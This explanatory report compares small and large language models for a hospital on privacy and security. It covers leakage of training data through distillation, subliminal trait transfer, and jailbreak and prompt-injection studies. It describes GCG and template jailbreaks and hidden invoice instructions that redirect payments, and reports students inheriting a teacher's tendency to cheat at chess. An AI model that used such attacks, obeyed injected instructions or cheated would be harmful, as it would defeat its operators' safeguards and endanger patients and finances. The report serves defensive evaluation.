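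To find out what came from the teacher, the researchers looked at 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised but the ordinary small model had not. The student reproduced 18 of them. A student trained with hard distillation reproduced 50, more than 2.7 times as many, although its overall memorisation rate was the same 0.07%. Customers of hosted models have to use hard distillation, which passes on more of the teacher's memorised text.

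The student in another model family, Qwen-3, inherited more, getting 27% of its memorised passages (roughly 700) from the teacher alone. That is still only about 2% of what its teacher had memorised.

These students also trained on the teacher's private text. In soft distillation, the student processed every passage and the teacher supplied the targets. In hard distillation, the researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each private passage and asked it to continue, which can lead it to reproduce memorised text. The results show that distillation is safer than ordinary fine-tuning on the same notes, but they don't show what would happen if the student never processed the notes.

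The text the student processes seems to matter a great deal. Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages that their Pythia student had memorised. They then distilled a new student from the same teacher, and it memorised only four. A developer could look for such passages before distillation, because a student is much more likely to memorise text that compresses well and that the teacher predicts easily. A classifier using just those two features separated memorised passages from others almost perfectly.

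Singh (2025), in *From Teacher to Student*, found that the details of the method can matter more than size. Singh fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 10,000 instructions and answers, a dataset closer in size to a hospital's. The 1.5-billion-parameter teacher memorised 65% of a sample of the answers.

| Training method | 120 million parameters | 760 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.0% | 52.3% |
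| Soft distillation | 10.0% | 47.2% |
| Hard distillation | 12.9% | 31.5% |
| Soft distillation, reverse KL | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Reverse KL swaps the teacher and student in the loss, so the student is penalised most for giving a high probability to outputs that the teacher gives a low one. With that method, the larger student memorised far less than the smallest ordinarily fine-tuned model. Standard soft distillation barely reduced memorisation in the larger student. This suggests that the large reductions Borkar and colleagues measured may not carry over to small datasets and students close to the teacher's size, though Singh tested only one dataset.

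### Attacks that find the teacher's records

In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) tested distillation in which students never process the teachers' records, the arrangement that should protect the notes best. They split about 11,000 instructions and answers in half, fine-tuned teachers on one half and distilled students on the other. They then ran seven membership inference attacks on students made with six distillation methods.

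None of the distillation methods hid the teachers' records completely. Depending on the method, the highest attack scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The top score came from a student trained on text it had generated. Smaller students leaked less but were also less useful. The average score fell from 0.61 for a GPT-2 student with 774 million parameters to 0.58 for one with 124 million.

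Although the average scores were still well above chance, distillation removed most of the leakage that would let an attacker confidently identify a particular patient. When allowed to wrongly flag only 1% of non-members, the attacks caught on average about 1.8% of the records behind the OPT students, compared with 1% for guessing. The best attack on the OPT teacher caught 69%.

A student can reveal the teacher's private records even if it was never trained on them, because each record changes how the teacher responds to other inputs. If the teacher learned from a patient with an unusual combination of symptoms, it may answer questions about similar patients differently, and the student copies those answers. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that attacks can succeed without querying the target model on the private records, by using other inputs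 whose responses the records strongly influence. The attacks worked best when the student's data resembled the teacher's, as it would if a hospital distilled its model on published case reports.

In very small models, soft targets can even transmit memorised answers. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a teacher to memorise a set of points, each randomly given one of three labels, then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for 60% of them. Guessing would have got about a third of the remaining labels right, but the student got about half. When a small transformer (the design behind language models) was tested on addition, some students recovered all the held-out answers. The students had the same architecture as their teachers and could reconstruct the teacher's whole behaviour from its probabilities, which is much harder for a small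 student of a large language model.

Raising the temperature used in distillation can reduce some privacy risks and increase others. Behrens and Zdeborová found that higher temperatures leaked more of the teacher's memorised data, and Jagielski and colleagues found that they made students more vulnerable to membership inference. But Borkar and colleagues found that raising the temperature reduced word-for-word memorisation. A hospital that chose the temperature using only an extraction test could therefore make it easier to infer whether a patient's record was in the training data.

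Newer training methods, such as on-policy distillation, need their own tests. In this method, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The teacher may also have a confidential reference answer, such as a specialist's diagnosis, that the student never receives. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) attacked 15 such students in mathematics, medicine and programming. They sampled new answers from each student and looked for tokens to which the student gave a higher probability than any of eight comparison models did. The comparison models were trained without the record being tested.

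The new attack had an average score of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student model. On one mathematics student model, a standard test of how well the model predicted the reference answer scored 0.516, which means it detected almost nothing. A hospital running only that test would have concluded that the model was safe. But the new attack required the attacker to already have the full record, know how the developer had trained the student, and have similar data for training comparison models. For the main results, the attacker also needed the student's token probabilities, which are easy to get from an open-weight model.

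*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) compares 12 ready-made pairs of teacher and student models and concludes that distillation makes it easier to identify which records were in the training data. Most of the differences between teachers and students were not statistically significant, and teachers protected these records better in 7 of the 10 that were. The researchers also chose the cut-off for flagging a record at random, within limits.

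Their main example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, shows why this is a problem. They report that the attack flagged about 77% of members and 73% of non-members on the student, and about 44% of both groups on the teacher. The attack was therefore close to guessing on both models, and it labelled records as members more often on the student. This is weak evidence that students expose members more. Zhang and colleagues, who trained their own pairs and controlled which records each model processed, found the opposite.

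### Why extraction can fail when membership inference works

An extraction test succeeds only if the student reproduces a long passage exactly, while a membership attack can combine many small clues. Suppose the teacher's influence raises the probability the student assigns to each correct token in a 50-token passage from 30% to 33%. The student will almost never reproduce the passage, because other tokens will often be more likely. Even if each correct token had a 90% chance of being the student's top choice, the chance of getting all 50 right would be about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). But the passage as a whole has become about 117 times as probable (1.1⁵⁰), and an attacker who knows how probable it would have been without the teacher's influence can detect that change.

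The two tests can also flag different kinds of records. Zhang and colleagues found that membership attacks worked best on creative writing and open-ended questions, with scores close to 0.90, and worst on classification and questions about a supplied text, with scores below 0.60. Extraction showed the reverse pattern. This is probably because a model can often produce a short label or copy an answer from the prompt without having memorised anything, while a distinctive piece of writing is hard to reproduce but affects the model in a way that membership attacks can detect.

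Membership inference usually requires the attacker to already have the note, but extraction could reveal a diagnosis to someone who knew only how the note began.

### Distillation with a guarantee

Ordinary distillation does not guarantee the privacy of the teacher's training data, because nothing limits how much one record can change the teacher's answers. The teacher may memorise some patients' notes and not others, and no step in the student's training limits how much any one note can affect the student.

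Private aggregation of teacher ensembles (PATE), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed, adds such a limit. Suppose a hospital wants a small model that sorts referral letters into urgent, routine and misdirected:

1. It divides its patients into 100 groups and trains a separate teacher on each group's records.
2. It shows all the teachers a public or invented letter, and each votes for a category.
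3. It adds random noise to the three vote counts and keeps only the category with the highest total.
4. It repeats this for other letters, trains a student on the letters and winning categories, and releases only the student.

Each patient's records reach only one teacher, so removing a patient can change at most one vote in each count. If the count is 85 to 12 to 3, one vote makes no practical difference. If it is 50 to 49 to 1, one patient could decide the outcome, but the noise hides whether that happened. The hospital can calculate an ε for the whole process from the amount of noise and the number of counts. The guarantee covers all of a patient's notes, however many there are, because they all went to the same teacher.

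Every vote uses some of the privacy budget, so the hospital can label only a limited number of letters, but running the finished student uses no more of it. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) applies the same principle with a different guarantee, which limits what an attacker can infer about data drawn at random from a larger pool. Its noise also produces some wrong labels, so the method trains the student only on examples where one answer clearly beats the rest.

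PATE is much better suited to classifying letters than to writing them. A 300-token discharge letter would need 300 votes, each among tens of thousands of possible tokens. Dividing the data among the teachers also weakens them. If 10,000 notes were split into 100 groups, each teacher would learn from only about 100 notes.

A hospital that needs generated text could instead train a single teacher with DP-SGD and distil from it. The student would inherit the teacher's guarantee, but only if the hospital distilled on public or invented text. Distilling on the notes themselves, as Borkar and colleagues did with their private passages, would expose the student to the records again and void the guarantee.

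### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every patient detail from the distillation text may not remove everything the teacher could pass on. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, the answer is often cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

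According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), the instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal calculations in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it chooses. A student trained to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the preference. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. Models trained separately represent cats differently, which would explain why the effect is strong only when teacher and student start from the same base model.

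Researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of the student's parameters, and concluded that it was a by-product of LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The effect also mostly vanished when the student's general instructions at test time differed from those used in training. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) achieved transfer without LoRA by altering the teacher's internal calculations.

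*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) resolved much of the dispute. With 25,800 number lists, a student with all its parameters trained named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with the smallest LoRA setting. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats. LoRA therefore makes the effect much easier to produce but isn't necessary for it. This creates a trade-off for a hospital, because LoRA is also the cheap way to fine-tune and had fairly low leakage in private fine-tuning.

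More complex behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none of those with men's names. In another test, they gave a teacher a tendency to cheat at computer chess. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

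Soft distillation made some of this transfer stronger. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of an arbitrary mathematical function, then had it write lists of words and answers to everyday instructions. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on this text could partly predict the function's outputs, and its predictions explained 38% of their variation. The predictions of a student trained only on the text itself explained none. Soft distillation passed on more of this hidden skill than hard distillation did, although it passed on less memorised text in Borkar and colleagues' tests.

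These experiments transferred preferences, skills and rules, not individual records, so they don't show that a patient's diagnosis could pass from teacher to student through a list of numbers. Medical text may also be a poor way to transmit hidden information. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) found that random numbers and gibberish transferred a hidden preference better than medical text did.

The risk is also lower when a hospital compresses a large model into a small one, because a 70-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student usually start from different base models, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer in that situation. The risk is higher if the hospital fine-tunes one copy of a model on real notes, uses it to write artificial notes, and trains a second copy of the same model on the artificial notes.

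## Are small models easier to jailbreak than large ones?

Very small models are usually easier to jailbreak than very large ones, but researchers haven't fully separated the effect of size from that of how developers train and run the models. Among models with fewer than about 5 billion parameters, training matters more than size, and some attacks work better on the larger ones. Hosted frontier models can also have filters around them, which a hospital running its own small model would have to add itself.

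A jailbreak is meant to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse, unlike the attacks on memorised or distilled data, which are meant to recover what a model learned in training.

### Models that differ only in size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compares models from the Pythia family, which share the same data and training, to isolate the effect of size. The researchers turned these models into classifiers of 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. A classifier chooses a label, such as spam or not spam, so it is easy to tell whether an attack has worked. The researchers counted only texts that a model had labelled correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes didn't look like successful attacks.

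The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text. It uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens, keeps the best one, and repeats. Running it directly on a model requires access to the weights.

When the models had to label film reviews as positive or negative, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the models had to compare the lengths of two words.

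Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, a newer family, at 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were somewhat better protected on film reviews but not on spam, and the differences between sizes were generally smaller than for Pythia.

These classifiers had no safety training, but the chat versions of Qwen2.5 do. When the researchers attacked the chat models to make them answer harmful questions, larger models were consistently harder to jailbreak. The researchers suspect that larger models learn more from the same safety training. Even without an attack, the smallest chat model refused only about 56% of the harmful questions, compared with 98% for the largest.

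### Training a model to resist attacks

Developers can make a model more robust through adversarial training, which means training it on examples of attacks against it. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of a classifier with altered texts, added 200 of those texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size.

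Larger models needed fewer rounds, and therefore fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took much more computation, so the smaller models needed less computation in total. A large model that started with an advantage kept it but didn't extend it.

Larger models did have an advantage when the attacker changed where the attack appeared. The models had trained on attacks that added tokens at the end of a text. When the researchers moved those tokens to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, the training didn't reliably help models of any size.

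The researchers also studied whether defenders can keep up with attackers who have more computing power. For each model size, they measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. They plotted the results on logarithmic scales and drew a straight trend line for each size. Such a line corresponds to the formula

A = k × Dˢ

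where D is the defender's computation, A is the attacker's, k is a constant and s is the slope of the line. With a slope of 1, the attacker would have to double their computation whenever the defender doubled theirs. The slope was below 1 at every size, so the attacker could keep up by spending less than twice as much. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

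With the same amount of compute spent on defence, larger models took more compute to attack. If this trend continued, very large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. That is a long extrapolation from spam classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. The comparison also leaves out one advantage for the defender, who does the training once, whereas the attackers in this study had to search for new tokens for every text.

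### How much depends on luck

Two models can differ in robustness partly because of chance events in training. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 published models of 1 billion parameters each, three for each of 25 sets of pretraining data. The three models in each set differed only in their random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. The researchers gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They then collected 20 responses from each of the resulting 150 models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

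| What two models have in common | Correlation between the prompts that break them |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety training in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks worked therefore depended much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data. The researchers also repeated one run with its original seed, but the new models resembled the originals only slightly more than models with a different seed did. Tiny differences in how processors carry out calculations can apparently change the outcome of training.

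The choice of data accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in how often jailbreaks worked, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%. A single model's jailbreak success rate typically differed by 3.4 percentage points from the average for models trained on the same data. If other models vary as much, a gap of almost 10 points between two of them could be due to chance. Most comparisons of small and large models use one pretraining run of each, so they can't rule this out.

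Chang and colleagues found the same pattern of successful prompts in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. They did not go beyond 1 billion parameters because repeating the pretraining of larger models is very expensive.

The researchers also compared 91 jailbreak templates, which are standard texts that an attacker can wrap around any request. The best template for one model was also the best for a copy with reordered safety training in 67% of cases, but in only 27% of cases for a model from another pretraining run. If a hospital builds on a popular open-weight model, an attacker can download the same model and search for jailbreaks that work on it. The results suggest that many of these may also work on the hospital's version, although the study didn't test copies with different fine-tuning.

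### Comparing released models

Released models cover a much wider range of sizes. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested 12 of them, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests and then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. The table shows how often nine of the models complied, and how often their replies to the templates were too confused to be a clear refusal or a clear answer.

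| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | With a template | Confused replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% |
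| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% | 0.8% |

The gap between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models is far too big to come from the kind of chance variation that Chang and colleagues measured. But two models don't fit the trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini complied about half as often as the slightly smaller Llama 3.2, and Mixtral did much worse than Llama 3.1 even though both are large. Mixtral may have done worse because it uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token, or because it was the oldest model in the test.

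Small models seem to do worse with templates mainly because they are worse at refusing in the first place. The templates increased the success rate by 59 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and by 11 for the largest, but small models also complied more often without them. Pal therefore compared the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The templates multiplied the odds by about 18 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 8 for the largest, and by between 6 and 18 for all 12 models. Under plausible assumptions about scoring errors, the average difference between small and large models almost disappeared.

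### Size matters little among small models

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focused on models that could run on a phone or laptop, testing 59 with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, ranging from plain requests to automated searches for a working attack. The average success rate was above 40% for 61% of the models. More than a third of the models answered over half of the questions without any jailbreak.

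Within this group, model size had almost no relationship with the average success rate of attacks. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.11 and could easily have been chance. Models trained on more text were better at refusing plain requests, but no better at resisting more advanced attacks.

Wang and colleagues found that the training method clearly affected how easily a model could be jailbroken. Some developers fine-tune a model on example answers and then add a second stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains it to favour some answers over others. Models with only the first stage were usually harder to jailbreak. For the 2-billion-parameter MiniCPM, the average jailbreak success rate was 41.7% without the second stage and 60.5% with it. A developer who adds this stage to make a model more helpful could therefore weaken its refusals. The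 effect may depend on which answers the training favours, because the same method can also teach a model to refuse.

In the same tests, the 12-billion-parameter version of StableLM 2 answered 19% of the plain requests, compared with 76% for the 1.6-billion-parameter version. The gap was smaller across all the methods, with average success rates of 51% for the larger version and 68% for the smaller one. The larger version of Qwen3 was no more resistant overall, as its 14-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions both averaged about 41%.

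### Attacks that work better on larger models

A more capable model can follow a more complicated attack. Wang and colleagues found that two attacks that use elaborate, meaningful text worked better on the larger models they tested, with rank correlations between model size and attack success of 0.44 and 0.50. One of them succeeded 34% of the time against a SmolLM2 model with about 360 million parameters and 61% of the time against the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

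Some small models resisted attacks only because they didn't understand them. The MobiLlama models lost track of what the attacker wanted when a harmless conversation gradually moved towards a forbidden topic, so this attack worked less than 10% of the time. Small models also did well against harmful requests in less common languages because they had little ability in those languages. Poor understanding isn't a reliable safeguard, because it goes away when the developer improves the model, and the same model may answer a plain harmful request in English.

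Larger models can also be more vulnerable when attackers interfere with their reasoning, which many recent models write out before they answer. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models a harmless question and then inserting a harmful question, with a short jailbreak, into their reasoning. The tests covered three model families, with models of between 7 and 70 billion parameters. In each family, the smallest model was the most resistant to the attack and the most likely to return to the original question.

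Whether larger models in the R1-Distill family resisted attacks better than smaller ones depended on where the attack came from. They did when the harmful question was in the user's message. Someone who runs an open-weight model can edit its thinking directly, but users of hosted models generally can't. Yang and colleagues warn that harmful text could still get in through a web search or other tool a model uses while thinking.

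Several other results contradict the simple rule that larger models are safer. Pal cites HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, which found no link between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Pal also cites a study of models distilled from DeepSeek, in which GCG succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion. R1-Distill is a family of this kind, so larger models of the same type can be more resistant to one attack but less resistant to another. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attack success rose and then fell with size in three families, peaking between 9 and 14 billion parameters.

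### Why the studies disagree

The range of sizes explains part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues compared many families within a narrow range, where differences in training could easily hide a modest effect of size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) has a similar problem, since it tested seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be safer, but with so few models the trend could have been chance (p = 0.12). The 7-billion-parameter Mistral gave at least partly harmful answers 62% of the time, twice as often as a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

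How the models were run may explain more. Pal ran every model below 8 billion parameters on a single GPU, with the weights compressed to 4 bits. The larger models ran on providers' servers, probably with less compression and possibly with extra filters. The providers also used different settings for choosing each token. In the Qwen2.5 family, the jailbreak success rate fell by about 20 points between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and by about 39 points between 7 and 72 billion. The larger fall coincides with the switch from local to hosted models, and it is in the range where HarmBench, which used the same settings for every model, found no effect of size.

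According to earlier work that Pal cites, 4-bit compression usually changes refusals only slightly, so it probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Pal recommends testing the same model with and without compression, but didn't do so. Pal's large Llama also belongs to a different generation from the small ones, and developers have become better at safety training over time.

Scoring errors can also create false differences between models. Niloy and Rahaman first used a program that looked for standard refusal phrases. By that measure, Llama 3.1 appeared much easier to jailbreak than Llama 3, at 40.8% compared with 16.8%. But the program recognised only straight apostrophes, and Llama 3.1 often wrote refusals with curly ones. When a language model scored the same answers, the rates were 18.4% for Llama 3.1 and 17.2% for Llama 3.

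Language models make mistakes as judges too. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the average success rate was 52.8% based on the judge's labels, but checking those labels reduced the estimate to 27.8%. Pal found that the judge and a human reviewer agreed least on the models with the highest success rates, which were mostly small. When Pal assumed that every confused reply had been wrongly counted as a success, the smallest Qwen2.5 model still had a rate of about 40%, compared with 11% for the largest. Phi-3.5-mini's rate, however, fell to 16%, about the same as that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Scoring errors could therefore exaggerate the difference between small and large models but are unlikely to explain all of it.

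The evidence is strongest that larger models in a family are usually better at refusing plain requests and simple jailbreak templates, especially when the smallest models have fewer than a few billion parameters. The evidence is mixed for attacks that adapt to the model. A hospital choosing between a 3-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one should test both, because the developer's training could easily matter more than the extra parameters.

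### The model and the product around it

Studies of downloaded models test the model alone, but someone attacking a hosted model also has to get past the provider's safeguards. Providers can check the request, the model's written reasoning, its internal calculations and the finished answer. A jailbreak that gets the model to answer may still fail because a separate filter blocks the text.

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested complete products of this kind for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 techniques that anyone could find or adapt, such as role play and encoded text. Software chose 1,000 combinations of these techniques at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

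They tried these on 360 requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tested each combination on eight requests per subject and continued only with combinations that worked at least half the time. A combination counted as universal if it eventually succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one subject. The cost estimates are for random search. The figure for the two models that withstood the attacks comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

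| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | At least $14,000 |

All four were flagship models, so capability alone can't explain such large differences. The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that a model's capability is a poor predictor of how well it resists jailbreaks. Newer versions weren't always safer. The biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked in Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks in the newer version overall. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. But they tested each product as a whole, so they can't tell how much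 of the protection came from the model and how much from the filters.

A model that scored zero may still have jailbreaks. Zero successes in 1,000 random attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, which would be hundreds of thousands of the more than 100 million possible combinations. The automated scoring also missed about 24% of the successful answers that human reviewers identified. Most importantly, the test left out attacks that learn from a model's responses, which take more resources but can work especially well against well-defended models. FAR.AI plans to update the results as developers release new models.

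*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about the UK AI Security Institute's tests, reported that skilled testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time this took for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Breaking the safeguards on biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers concentrate on the most dangerous subjects. A hospital that pays for a frontier model may therefore get much less protection against requests for help with insurance fraud than against biological misuse. Davies also found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

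### Can a small model have the same filters?

Most of these defences don't depend on model size. A filter that checks requests and answers can be a separate program, so a hospital could run one alongside a small model on its own server. The hospital would also have access to the model's written reasoning and internal calculations, which it wouldn't have with a hosted model. But it would have to choose, test and update the filters itself, while frontier developers have teams doing this and see attacks on many customers.

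A good filter can need more memory than the model it protects. Chang and colleagues checked their results with the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 16 gigabytes, compared with 6 for a 3-billion-parameter model. The two would fit together on a server with a 24-gigabyte GPU, with little room to spare, but not on an ordinary phone. Wang and colleagues describe this as a basic difference between small models on personal devices and large ones in data centres.

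In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested five lightweight defences on ten open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. These included screening the input, comparing it with known attacks, asking the model to check its own answer, and generating several answers and choosing the safest. The defences stopped simple attacks, but long prompts with many steps of reasoning consistently got past them.

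The simplest defence is an instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests however the user presents them. When Niloy and Rahaman added one, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 50% to 10% for Mistral 7B and from 45% to 5% for Llama 3.1 8B. These results are encouraging, but they used only 20 prompts per model and scored the responses with the program that misread curly apostrophes. They also didn't measure how often the instruction led the models to refuse harmless requests, which a hospital would need to know because ordinary clinical notes mention overdoses, self-harm and dangerous drugs.

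The same study showed that a defence can work for one model and not another. Having the model rephrase each request before answering reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama from 45% to 5%, but on Mistral the rate rose from 50% to 60%, a difference of only two prompts. Wang and colleagues similarly found that defences that change the prompt worked inconsistently across small models. Adversarial training worked better against attacks like those used in the training, but poorly against attacks spread over a conversation.

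Monitoring a model's internal calculations could be an alternative that needs little computing power, since a very small program can do it. Some evidence suggests this would be harder with the smallest models. Pal measured how well a model's internal signals for refusing and complying were separated, by dividing the distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups. With jailbreak templates, this ratio fell from 6.8 to 4.0 for Phi-3.5-mini, which still left the groups well separated. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model it fell from 1.6 to 0.4, so the groups largely overlapped. Pal compared only these two models, which differ in training as well as size.

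Filters can also fail in the same way as the models they protect. Many are classifiers, like the models Howe and colleagues attacked, and making those models larger didn't reliably make them more robust. An attacker with a copy of an open filter can practise on it in private.

Where the model runs determines whether an attacker can avoid the filter. If hospital staff can reach the model only through the hospital's software, every request has to pass through the filter. An attacker who controls the device the model runs on can turn the filter off or run the model without it. A provider could put the same filters around a small hosted model as around its flagship, which might make the small model harder to jailbreak than a much larger one running without protection.

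### What an attacker gets from a weaker model

A model can have a high jailbreak success rate without being dangerous, because its answers may be useless. Wang and colleagues found that many of the weaker small models repeated themselves after a successful jailbreak. A TinyLlama model with 1.1 billion parameters, for example, kept repeating generic phrases instead of giving specific instructions. The two larger models in the study repeated themselves much less and could give varied, logically ordered instructions.

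Other studies suggest that success rates overstate the practical danger of small models. Niloy and Rahaman counted even partly harmful answers as harmful, which gave an average rate of 29.1% across the seven models they tested. Only 2.6% of the answers contained harmful content that someone could readily use.

Frontier models don't have this limitation to the same degree. Timm and colleagues cite an earlier study showing that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, and a 2026 study finding that this effect disappears as models become more capable. Suppose a jailbreak works on a small model 70% of the time, but only 10% of the resulting answers are usable. An attacker would get 7 usable answers from 100 attempts. If a jailbreak works on a large model 12% of the time and 90% of the answers are usable, the attacker would get about 11. Those answers could also cover subjects the small model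 can't answer questions about.

Large open-weight models are highly capable, and users can remove their safeguards. FAR.AI researchers used a jailbroken copy of one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write many of the harmful requests for their tests. An attacker who wants expert help with a weapon has little reason to attack a hospital's 3-billion-parameter model when they can download a much more capable one.

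Even a small model is capable enough for some kinds of harm, such as writing abusive messages or a convincing scam email. With jailbreak templates, the smallest Qwen2.5 model Pal tested complied with 88% of cybercrime requests but 54% of requests about weapons of mass destruction. The scoring didn't measure whether the cybercrime answers would work.

A weak answer from a chatbot that gives patients medical advice can be more harmful than a good one. If a patient jailbreaks the chatbot into recommending a dose, a small model may be more likely to get the dose wrong. A tool that drafts discharge letters carries less of this risk because only staff type into it and a doctor checks the result. Its more serious weakness is prompt injection, since the referral letters it reads come from outside the hospital.

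## Does a narrow job shrink the attack surface?

A narrow job makes a system harder to exploit if the software around the model enforces the limits, but the same software would protect a frontier model equally well. Training a model for one job usually restricts what it can do much less than that software does, and can weaken its refusals. Replacing one general model with many specialists also creates more connections to defend.

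An attack surface is every point where an attacker can reach or influence a system. For the hospital's letter-drafting model, it includes every referral letter from outside.

### Two ways to process an invoice

The case for narrow systems rests on the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under it, a program should have only the permissions its job requires, so that an attacker who takes it over can do little beyond that job.

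Suppose the hospital's finance office wants help with invoices. It could build an invoice reader, which processes one document at a time and fills in five fields: supplier, invoice number, date, currency and amount. The supplier must be on the hospital's approved list. Ordinary software then looks up the supplier's bank account in the hospital's records and holds any invoice that exceeds the purchase order by more than 5%. Alternatively, the office could give a general agent access to its mailbox, a web browser and the payment system.

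An attacker sends each system an invoice with hidden instructions. The table assumes the worst case, in which the model obeys them completely.

| Attacker's aim | Invoice reader | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect a payment to a new account | Blocked, because the account number comes from the hospital's records | Possible, up to the agent's payment limit |
| Inflate the amount | Possible, up to 5% above the order and payable only to an approved supplier | Possible, up to the payment limit |
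| Steal emails | Blocked, because the model can't open the mailbox | Possible, by sending them out or putting their text in a web address |
| Attack other people | Blocked, because the model can't send messages | Possible, by forwarding the malicious invoice |

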